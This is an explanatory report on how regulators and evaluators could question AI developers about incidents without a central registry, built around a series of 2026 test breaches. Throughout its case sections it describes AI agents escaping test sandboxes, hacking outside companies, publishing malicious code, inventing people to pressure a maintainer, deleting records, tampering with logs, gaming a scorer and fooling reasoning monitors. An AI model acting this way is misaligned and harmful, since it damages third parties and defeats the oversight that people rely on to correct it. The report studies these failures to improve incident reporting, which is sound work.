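# Querying independent AI developers about incidents and hazardous capabilities without a central registry

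## What it means to question AI developers without a central registry

The companies that build AI models hold most of the evidence about what those models have done wrong and what dangerous things they can do. Regulators, outside evaluators and other developers often need that evidence. They could get it from a central registry, a single database run by one body, to which every company submits copies of its reports. In a federated query, the records stay with the companies. Someone sends a question to many companies at once, and each searches its own records and returns only an answer. Drug regulators and financial investigators have worked this way for years, but in AI the practice is new and mostly improvised.

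The questions usually concern incidents or hazardous capabilities. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, whether in testing, inside the company or in public use. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. A hazardous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can have such a capability for months before any incident happens.

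### Who holds the records

Developers record their models' behaviour in several places. Test transcripts are step-by-step logs of what a model wrote and did during a test, and a large developer has an enormous number of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through roughly 481 million in one search in 2026, according to its assessment of the incidents that prompted the search. Usage logs cover what customers typed and what the model answered. Capability evaluations measure how far a model could help someone do serious damage, such as by writing malware. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists evaluation results, incident descriptions and evidence of dangerous capabilities among the things developers should disclose to governments.

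Developers do not hold all the records, because outside firms build and run some of the tests and government bodies run their own. According to a letter from the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed in August 2026 that agents running on an Anthropic model had attacked real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, has no logs of what other people's copies do.

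Outsiders see very little of what happens inside AI developers, and even the victims of an incident may not know that it has happened. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests in 2026, and the two organisations it had been able to contact by the end of July had not detected anything. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to the transcripts by signing an agreement with Anthropic. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. An evaluator without such an agreement has to work from whatever the company publishes.

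### Reports and queries

Most rules and proposals so far rely on incident reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this reporting as reactive and one-way, with a company notifying an authority when an event meets defined criteria. The paper is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another.

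The United States moved in this direction in October 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, NIST, the US standards agency, and two security agencies published voluntary guidance. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not the actions affect anyone outside the company.

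Anyone querying a developer can choose what to ask and when, without waiting for an event that triggers a reporting rule. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them, which an incident notice might well leave out.

The difference between questioning developers and requiring them to report matters most for incidents that nobody has noticed. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped in August, because Anthropic did not yet know about the tip. A question from outside can prompt the search that finds such an incident. Something similar happened in July, when Anthropic began a look-back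 review of old logs for incidents that had gone unnoticed. It did so only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review uncovered intrusions dating back to April.

Reporting rules also have thresholds, and much of what regulators would like to know falls below them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that some near misses will not meet formal thresholds and would leave them to voluntary sharing. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a rule that applies only after harm would miss most of the evidence. Someone questioning developers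 directly can ask about near misses too.

Regulators can only ask about what occurs to them. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model told to fill out a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A regulator would probably not have thought to ask about that. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, so a regulator that replaced reporting with queries would probably miss the strangest cases.

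### Two questions, four steps

A federated query has four steps: routing, local search, reply, and combining the replies. The difficulty of each step depends a good deal on the question. A question might be about an event, such as "Has any of your models entered an outside system without permission since January?", or about an ability, such as "Has any model crossed your own danger threshold for biological or cyber risk?"

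Routing means deciding who receives the question and getting it to them. A list of developers is enough for the threshold question, because each developer sets its own threshold and judges its own models against it. The intrusion question needs a longer list, because a testing firm or government institute may hold the only full log of an exercise, and an asker who writes only to developers could miss what happened on someone else's machines. The asker need not maintain the list alone. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of railway accidents, ecological damage and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and forwards each to the agency responsible. That centre handles incoming reports, but a similar service could send questions out to the organisations on the list.

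Each recipient then searches its own records for an answer. For the threshold question, this is close to looking something up, because somebody at the company should already have written down a conclusion about each major model. The intrusion question is much harder because transcripts aren't labeled "intrusion". In its largest search, Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others "of similar or worse severity".

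Anthropic widened the search because its July scan of about 141,000 test runs had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. An honest answer on 30 July would therefore have been three intrusions, the earliest in April, but some weeks later it would have been four, the earliest in January. Anyone who wants to rely on a developer's answer should probably ask more than once, or require developers to correct earlier replies.

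Other gaps come from the records themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, many chats ran without the usual biological safeguards. A search that started from those filters' alerts would presumably miss them.

The reply can be as short as a yes, a no or a number. A nil reply states that the developer searched and found nothing, whereas silence could also mean that nobody looked. A nil reply is worth little unless it gives the scope of the search, including the logs, dates and models covered and the cut-off for severity. The models need to be specified because a developer could easily read "your models" as the ones on sale, whereas Anthropic's four incidents involved, among others, an early version of one model and an internal research model that it did not plan to release.

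The wording of the question matters as much. One developer might say that the model that filed the visa forms did "enter an outside system", because it submitted a web form on a live government site. Another might not count the case, because the State Department said its systems had not been compromised. The case would very likely count if the question used the federal definition of a control incident.

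A short reply to the threshold question, such as "Yes, for cyber risk, in March", alerts a regulator but is of little use to an attacker, while the evaluation behind it may describe exactly what the model can do. Some developers have already promised governments similar notice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, listed a passage from Google DeepMind's safety framework among commitments to notify governments when a model crosses a red line, though it found no serious-incident reporting framework at the company.

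When adding up replies to the intrusion question, the asker has to avoid counting one event twice. The UK institute's test ran on an Anthropic model, so the institute and Anthropic could both truthfully report the same attack. Including dates and model names in each reply would let the asker match them, but would also reveal more. For the threshold question, a total such as "four of six said yes" is close to meaningless, because each developer has its own threshold, and a cautious company with a low one will say yes sooner than a careless company with a high one. The asker would do better to list each developer's threshold next to its answer, or to follow one developer's answers over time.

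### Public databases and plans for a registry

Several public databases already collect AI incidents from the outside. Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and has editors sort them. Atherton (2026) reported that its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 entries added in three months. AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, and the AI Vulnerability Database work similarly. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, compiles its own monitor of about 17,600 incidents and hazards from news articles.

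These databases depend on someone outside the company noticing an event and writing about it, which rarely happens with near misses in a laboratory. Kolt and colleagues observed that the AI Incident Database covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses, vulnerabilities and anticipated risks. Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from editors working through older reporting, including a concentrated collection from Kosovo, so a rise in entries may reflect more editing. McGregor had wanted companies and governments to add their own data, but he concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this "federated ecosystem" has not appeared as he hoped.

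Many researchers therefore want an official system. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports of others, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It argued that each channel alone leaves gaps. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET also wanted a standard classification of incidents and an independent agency to investigate the causes of serious ones.

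CSET calls this framework "federated", which can be misleading. A footnote defines it as a centralised framework that a single authority prescribes, with minimum requirements that other agencies and organisations adapt. Under that plan, reports still go to an outside body, and the agencies share a set of standards. A federated query instead sends a question to developers, who keep their own records. The two ideas are compatible, since developers who already classify incidents the same way would find a common question much easier to answer.

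Congress has taken up parts of the registry idea. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme, support common definitions and help build a national database. The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the most capable models to report safety incidents. It was still waiting for a committee hearing in September 2026, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

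### Should the records move?

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their records in-house, because incident logs and evaluations can reveal how a company builds its models. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest leaving architecture and training methods out of incident reports. A query can disclose even less, since the reply may be one word.

Legal exposure is the harder problem. McGregor argues that a candid written account of harm is just what a plaintiff's lawyer wants, and he points to a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand further lawsuits waiting on it. Leaving the records with the company helps less than it seems to, because a court can order the company to hand over its files, and plaintiffs can also request its replies to a regulator. The main advantage of a query is that a short answer need not include who knew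 what and when. Kolt and colleagues would also add a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use information reported in good faith against the company that reported it.

A registry would also be a single target for thieves. If it held every developer's biological and cyber evaluations, one break-in would reveal which models were most useful for an attack. This is a strong argument against a central registry of hazardous capabilities, but a fairly weak one against a registry of incidents such as a chatbot giving bad advice about refunds.

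A worldwide registry would need governments to agree on who holds it, and their reporting rules already differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California and the European Union set deadlines by severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. People can question companies in several countries without such an agreement, although a company may decline to answer someone who has no authority over it.

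The Federation of American Scientists proposes a central US hub that would start from the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, so that everyone reports the same kinds of events. Shared definitions are useful, but queries sent to each developer could use them too. A better reason to gather the reports in one place is to find patterns across companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, describes developers' data as deep but siloed. Someone who can read every company's reports might notice that one testing vendor's faulty set-up appears at several companies. With only counts from each developer, they would have to suspect the vendor already to know to ask about it.

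Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping registry requirements would burden developers, yield little useful information and invite litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which campaigns for a national database, replied that a company that takes part has documented evidence of due diligence to show a court.

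The most serious objection to federated queries is that the asker relies on each company's own search. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator asked carmakers about possible defects, its rules on which documents they had to hand over were vague. The carmakers denied that defects existed and gave misleading and confusing answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the issues the regulator had identified.

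A registry would only reduce this problem, because companies also decide what to put in their reports. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they want the government to mandate some disclosure. A registry does make it possible to check reports against other sources. Wei and Heim note that in US aviation, at least ten reporting systems besides the main one contributed reports of aircraft striking wildlife, and air traffic staff added detail to 7% of the reports that others had already submitted. Someone questioning a developer can get some of this benefit by also putting the intrusion question to the firms that run its tests and comparing the answers.

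## The 2026 test breaches and four developers' replies

In the summer of 2026, four large AI developers answered much the same question about whether their models had broken into anyone's systems during testing. No regulator organised this, although members of Congress later wrote to Anthropic. One company's disclosure prompted a second to search its logs, a testing firm that all four used alerted its other clients, and each developer decided for itself what to tell the public. This was in effect an unplanned federated query, with problems at nearly every step.

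### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) was the first developer to disclose, announcing on 21 July that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The company had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. California later decided that its reporting law did not cover the breach.

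Neither company had all the evidence at first. Hugging Face had caught an AI agent in its systems, shut it out and announced the attack the week before, but OpenAI had the logs of its models' activity. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed the unusual activity. It took an investigation to establish that the agent in Hugging Face's announcement was OpenAI's.

### One testing firm, four developers

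Anthropic began reviewing its past test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after seeing transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to run similar reviews.

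All three intrusions happened during exercises from Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models for several developers. A model has to find information hidden on a fictional company's machines. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. One Claude model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. The third broke into the systems of an unrelated company and stopped when it worked out that they were real.

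Anthropic told Irregular about this on 27 July. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website, again because of a shared name, and OpenAI (2026) published the case on 4 August. Meta confirmed a case of its own that week. Meta's model had hacked an outside service, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

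Google was the last of the four developers to respond. On 18 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during Irregular's tests in May. One company shared a name with the fictional target, and the model reached the other two while searching for that name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, so Google had presumably known about the breaches for about seven weeks before confirming them.

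The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same days, with a different cause. Its *Incident Report* describes running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

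Almost all of this behaviour came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, but one run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, according to OpenAI, reused an access key that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Neither developer's own records would have been much help with this, because the sequence involved two companies' models. AISI ran both models, so it could see the whole sequence. An asker who wants to find interactions between different companies' agents should start with whoever hosted them.

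### Getting the question to the right companies

Anthropic called on other laboratories in general to search their logs, but gave no deadline, standard wording or address for replies. Outsiders therefore could not tell a developer that searched and said nothing from one that did not search.

Irregular could do much better, because it knew who its clients were and which of them had used the faulty environment. It also did some of the searching. OpenAI's account of its case relies on Irregular's investigation, so Irregular was both the router and a record holder. A regulator would have needed Irregular's client list to do the same, and might not have thought of Irregular before Anthropic named it.

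Irregular was much less open with outsiders. On 7 August, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked whether any other clients had the same problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether that meant faulty set-ups or undisclosed break-ins. If Irregular had already told every affected laboratory by the end of July, as it later said, it knew about Google when it gave this answer.

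Irregular presumably had obligations to its clients, and a testing firm that names its clients to reporters may soon lose them. A regulator could question every client without seeing the client list if Irregular forwarded the question and told the regulator only how many clients had received it. The regulator could then tell whether any replies were missing.

Irregular described the first three companies' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and in September it confirmed that Google's belonged with them. Constantin thinks this changes how people should read the whole episode, since four laboratories losing control of four models is a story about what models can do, while one badly configured test is a story about managing a supplier. I would put it less strongly

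The shared fault explains why the models were online, but not why one Claude model stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on.

### Google's reason for not publishing

Google told the three companies what had happened, and a spokesperson told The Business Times that it had also notified authorities (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Google did not think the public needed to know. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, it reasoned that the break-ins were not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, because Gemini stopped each time it detected that it was in a real system, and that they had not harmed the companies.

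The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's internal research model also stopped and Anthropic published that case anyway. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the transcript, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the company now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Google may have done similar reruns with Gemini, but it has not published any.

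The second reason is a reasonable one for not issuing a press release, particularly as disclosure can bring lawsuits, but it is a poor basis for answering a regulator. Google could honestly answer no if asked "Has any model caused harm in testing?", but would have to answer yes, three times, if asked "Has any model entered an outside system without permission?" The questions sound similar, and a regulator who happened to ask only the first would learn nothing about what happened in May.

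### Anthropic's reply and its corrections

Anthropic's reply is the easiest of the four to check, because the company has since published what was wrong with it. AI agents did much of the July search, since there were a great many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. The first problem was that the search covered only runs in which the company believed a model could have got online. The fourth intrusion was in a run outside that group, so reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

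The missing runs came to light in August, before METR had analysed anything, apparently just because METR had to be given a complete set of records.

The fourth case happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried and failed eight times to quit the exercise, and then broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others because the model had tried to stop.

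The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as the first, and included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed only about 2% of the transcripts to Claude.

This search is much better, but it has limits. The first stage could have missed an agent that did damage inside Anthropic's own network without using the internet. At the second stage, one AI model judged the transcripts of others. In a separate test, Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitors as well. The big scan did catch that break-in, but Anthropic already knew about all four intrusions, so finding them again is only a modest test. An evaluator could set a harder one by planting invented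 intrusions in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police only after it had published the results of the scan of 481 million transcripts. Either the transcript was not included in the scan, the scan missed it, or it fell below the severity cut-off. Readers cannot tell which from the September reply.

The second correction concerned what the models had believed. In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that they thought the internet was part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs.

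Its main evidence came from rerunning the malicious-package case, which involved Mythos 5. Staff restarted the model partway through and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not find a single cause in the model's training.

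According to the July account, Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the company with the same name, had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September account adds that the model also deleted records.

Anthropic published a week after starting its search, and attributes both mistakes to speed. A regulator with a 72-hour deadline, like New York's, would probably get something like the July version. That would still be useful, since the three intrusions it described were real and their victims needed to know, but its explanation of why the models did it should be treated as provisional. A second reply some weeks later could also address whether it might happen again, which the July version could not. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

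### What METR has found so far

METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term would have ended in early November, though the two sides can extend it. METR does not seem to have published its findings on the four intrusions yet.

OpenAI has published a good deal about the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200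 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked for days on ways to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, and that this included trying to tamper with logs. Developers answer questions about incidents by searching their own logs. If models sometimes try to alter those logs, a developer should keep copies its models cannot reach, and say so in its reply.

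OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' report states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

Anthropic did the opposite in a separate METR study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important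 evidence it could and could not discuss.

A company could answer a federated query in a similar way, giving the asker a conclusion and keeping the evidence, while an outsider who has seen the evidence vouches for the conclusion. The asker would want both of METR's safeguards, which give the evaluator a say in what period it examines and let it report what the company removed. If METR's report on the four intrusions covers only the transcripts that Anthropic thought relevant, it will have the same weakness as Anthropic's first search, though the agreement to look outside the incident period should help.

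### How many incidents were there?

Mills's Axios article *Scoop* (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Anthropic had announced four intrusions that month, after searching 481 million transcripts. The tens of thousands of incidents and the four intrusions are counts of different things, so both figures can be right.

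Mills's sources were counting steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards, and some came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused any harm. Numbers of this size are easy to reach. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, and that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. The rate would be lower in ordinary tests, however, because the model could not complete the tasks in those experiments without escaping.

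The smaller counts vary with the unit as well:

| What happened | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests, all four developers | Underlying fault | 1 |
| Irregular's tests, all four developers | Break-in, as each developer counted them | 9 |
| Irregular's tests, Anthropic only | Break-in | 4 |
| Irregular's tests, Anthropic only | Test run that broke in | 7 |
| AISI's challenge | Test run with an unsanctioned action | 10 |
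| AISI's challenge | Unsanctioned action | 19 |

AISI warns that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents", because most came from one agent pursuing one plan. The total of nine for Irregular's tests may also include overlaps. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one break-in, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not named the organisations affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether two developers' models attacked the same one.

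Companies also disagree about what counts as a breach. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, but did not consider these interactions breaches. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that one of them, found by the research laboratory Transluce, was a failed attempt to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI's answer would include this episode only if the question covered attempts as well as breaches.

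Even if a question uses the federal definition of a control incident, a developer could answer no after its model broke into a real company. In Irregular's tests the connection was already open, so the developer could argue that its model had compromised no controls. An asker would do better to describe the event in plain terms, such as "a model gained access to a computer system belonging to someone outside the test", and to ask separately for the number of failed attempts.

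### What a "no" is worth

Suppose a regulator asks a developer whether it has had an incident of some clearly described kind, and the developer says no. How reassured should the regulator be? Let p be the chance, before asking, that there was an incident. Let d be the chance that the developer's search finds it if there was one, and h the chance that the developer then admits it. A developer with an incident says yes only if both things happen, which has probability dh, so it says no with probability 1 − dh. A developer without an incident always says no, assuming that nobody invents one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there was an incident despite the "no" is:

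p(1 − dh) / (p(1 − dh) + 1 − p)

If p = 0.5, d = 0.75 and h = 0.8, about 29% of denials are wrong. Out of 100 developers, 50 have had an incident, and 30 of those find it and admit it. The other 20 say no, as do the 50 that had nothing to report, so 20 of the 70 denials are wrong.

These inputs are illustrative. The 0.75 comes from Anthropic's first search, which found three of the four intrusions now known. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and 0.75 is probably too high because it leaves out any intrusions not yet found. The other two inputs are guesses.

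The formula still shows that even a perfect search, with h at 0.8, would only lower the 0.29 to 0.17, because finding an incident makes no difference if the developer will not admit it. A "no" also changes little if the regulator already has good reason to suspect the developer. For a company that had used Irregular's faulty environment, p might have been 0.9, and the chance of an incident after a "no" would be 0.78.

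Some of the "no" answers from 2026 were narrower than they looked. On 28 July OpenAI said that it had not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale of the Hugging Face breach. By late September the public knew that OpenAI's agents had hacked RubyGems, a free software distribution service, in May, and had broken into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, so that break-in happened no later than early July. Neither case makes the July statement false, because it covered only activity at the level of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's chief executive still described in September as the most severe incident the company had seen.

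METR (2026) answered more plainly, reporting on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations and promising more detail. This is close to a proper nil reply, but it omits how many runs the scan covered and how the scan worked, so d is hard to estimate.

The value of h probably depends on how the question arrives. Google confirmed its three break-ins once a newspaper had the story. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. Both companies were more forthcoming when someone else already had evidence than when they had only their own judgement to rely on. An open question from a regulator would fall somewhere between those two situations, and h might be higher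 if a false answer carried a penalty. h also depends on how the developer interprets the question, because a developer that sincerely reads it more narrowly than the regulator intended will say no, which has the same effect on the formula as a lie.

Asking again gives limited extra reassurance. If a developer runs two independent searches, each with d at 0.75, and is either willing to admit an incident both times or unwilling both times, the second denial lowers the chance of an incident from 0.29 to 0.20. Real searches are not independent. Repeating Anthropic's July scan would have missed the January case every time, because the scan did not include the relevant runs.

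Asking a second party works better. If the testing firm has its own copy of the logs and the same d and h as the developer, but its own reasons for talking or keeping quiet, two denials lower the chance to about 0.14. This requires the testing firm to answer, and Irregular declined to in August.

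## Industry exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

Irregular could warn other developers in July 2026 because they were its clients. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have an agreement for sharing warnings with each other. In August a coalition of technology companies proposed another exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies in either group would volunteer information rather than wait to be asked. A regulator could still find the groups useful, since each has a list of companies and some agreement on what they should tell each other.

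### What the Forum's members share

All of the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year working out what it should include. In May 2026, the companies sharing information under it were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

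The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) or data poisoning (tampering with its training data). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and a company might share who is behind one and what method they used. Capabilities of concern are hazardous capabilities, and the Forum counts the ability to act autonomously among them.

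The agreement has no separate category for incidents. A model that breaks into a stranger's server during a test has shown a capability of concern, so a member could probably share the case under that heading if it wanted to. The fault that put four developers' models online during Irregular's tests is harder to classify, because it was a mistake in a supplier's test set-up and the agreement covers dangers in or to the models themselves.

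The Forum has published little about how material moves between members. Before the agreement, it tested briefings on members' publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. The Forum says members may now use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all strictly for safety and security. These include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning incident response. Its announcement, progress update and brief do not explain whether the Forum keeps copies, whether every member receives everything, or whether one member can put a question to the others.

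Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much sharing happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms but does not describe any. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute judged the details of implementation and use unclear, and the later documents clarify little. They do not show which members share regularly and which share nothing. The Forum could partly address this by publishing how many items each member contributed in each category, without revealing their contents.

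The best-documented use of the channel is detecting model copying. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than starting from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but their terms of service forbid outsiders to build competing models this way. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

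The companies argue that copies may lack safeguards against, for example, helping someone create a deadly pathogen. US officials reportedly estimate that the copying also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Members therefore had a strong commercial reason to cooperate on the sharing that outsiders know most about. A company has much less to gain from telling its rivals that its own model broke into somebody's database.

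As of May 2026, the Forum still planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and to explore sharing with governments. In November it proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to the scores that security teams give software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. If members adopt it, an outsider could ask each company "Have you found a jailbreak in the top grade this year?" and get roughly comparable answers.

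### What SAFE would require

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. According to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. Hugging Face had a particular interest because OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers the month before.

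According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses.

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company would have to report even if its model had misidentified a real system as a simulation. Google's argument that Gemini stopped whenever it identified a system as real would not have excused the company from reporting. The draft also avoids the loophole in the federal definition of a control incident, because its test is whether the system got in without authorisation.

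Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the usual system for disclosing software flaws does not fit AI agents, because an agent that misuses its access leaves no bug to patch or assign an identifier to. He expects reports of near misses to be more useful than reports of breaches, since nobody publishes cases in which an agent probed a boundary and failed.

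A company would first notify the organisations its system had affected, as soon as possible. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also have to tell customers about a credible exposure of data within 72 hours. The company would send SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, and provide an update on its repairs within 90 days.

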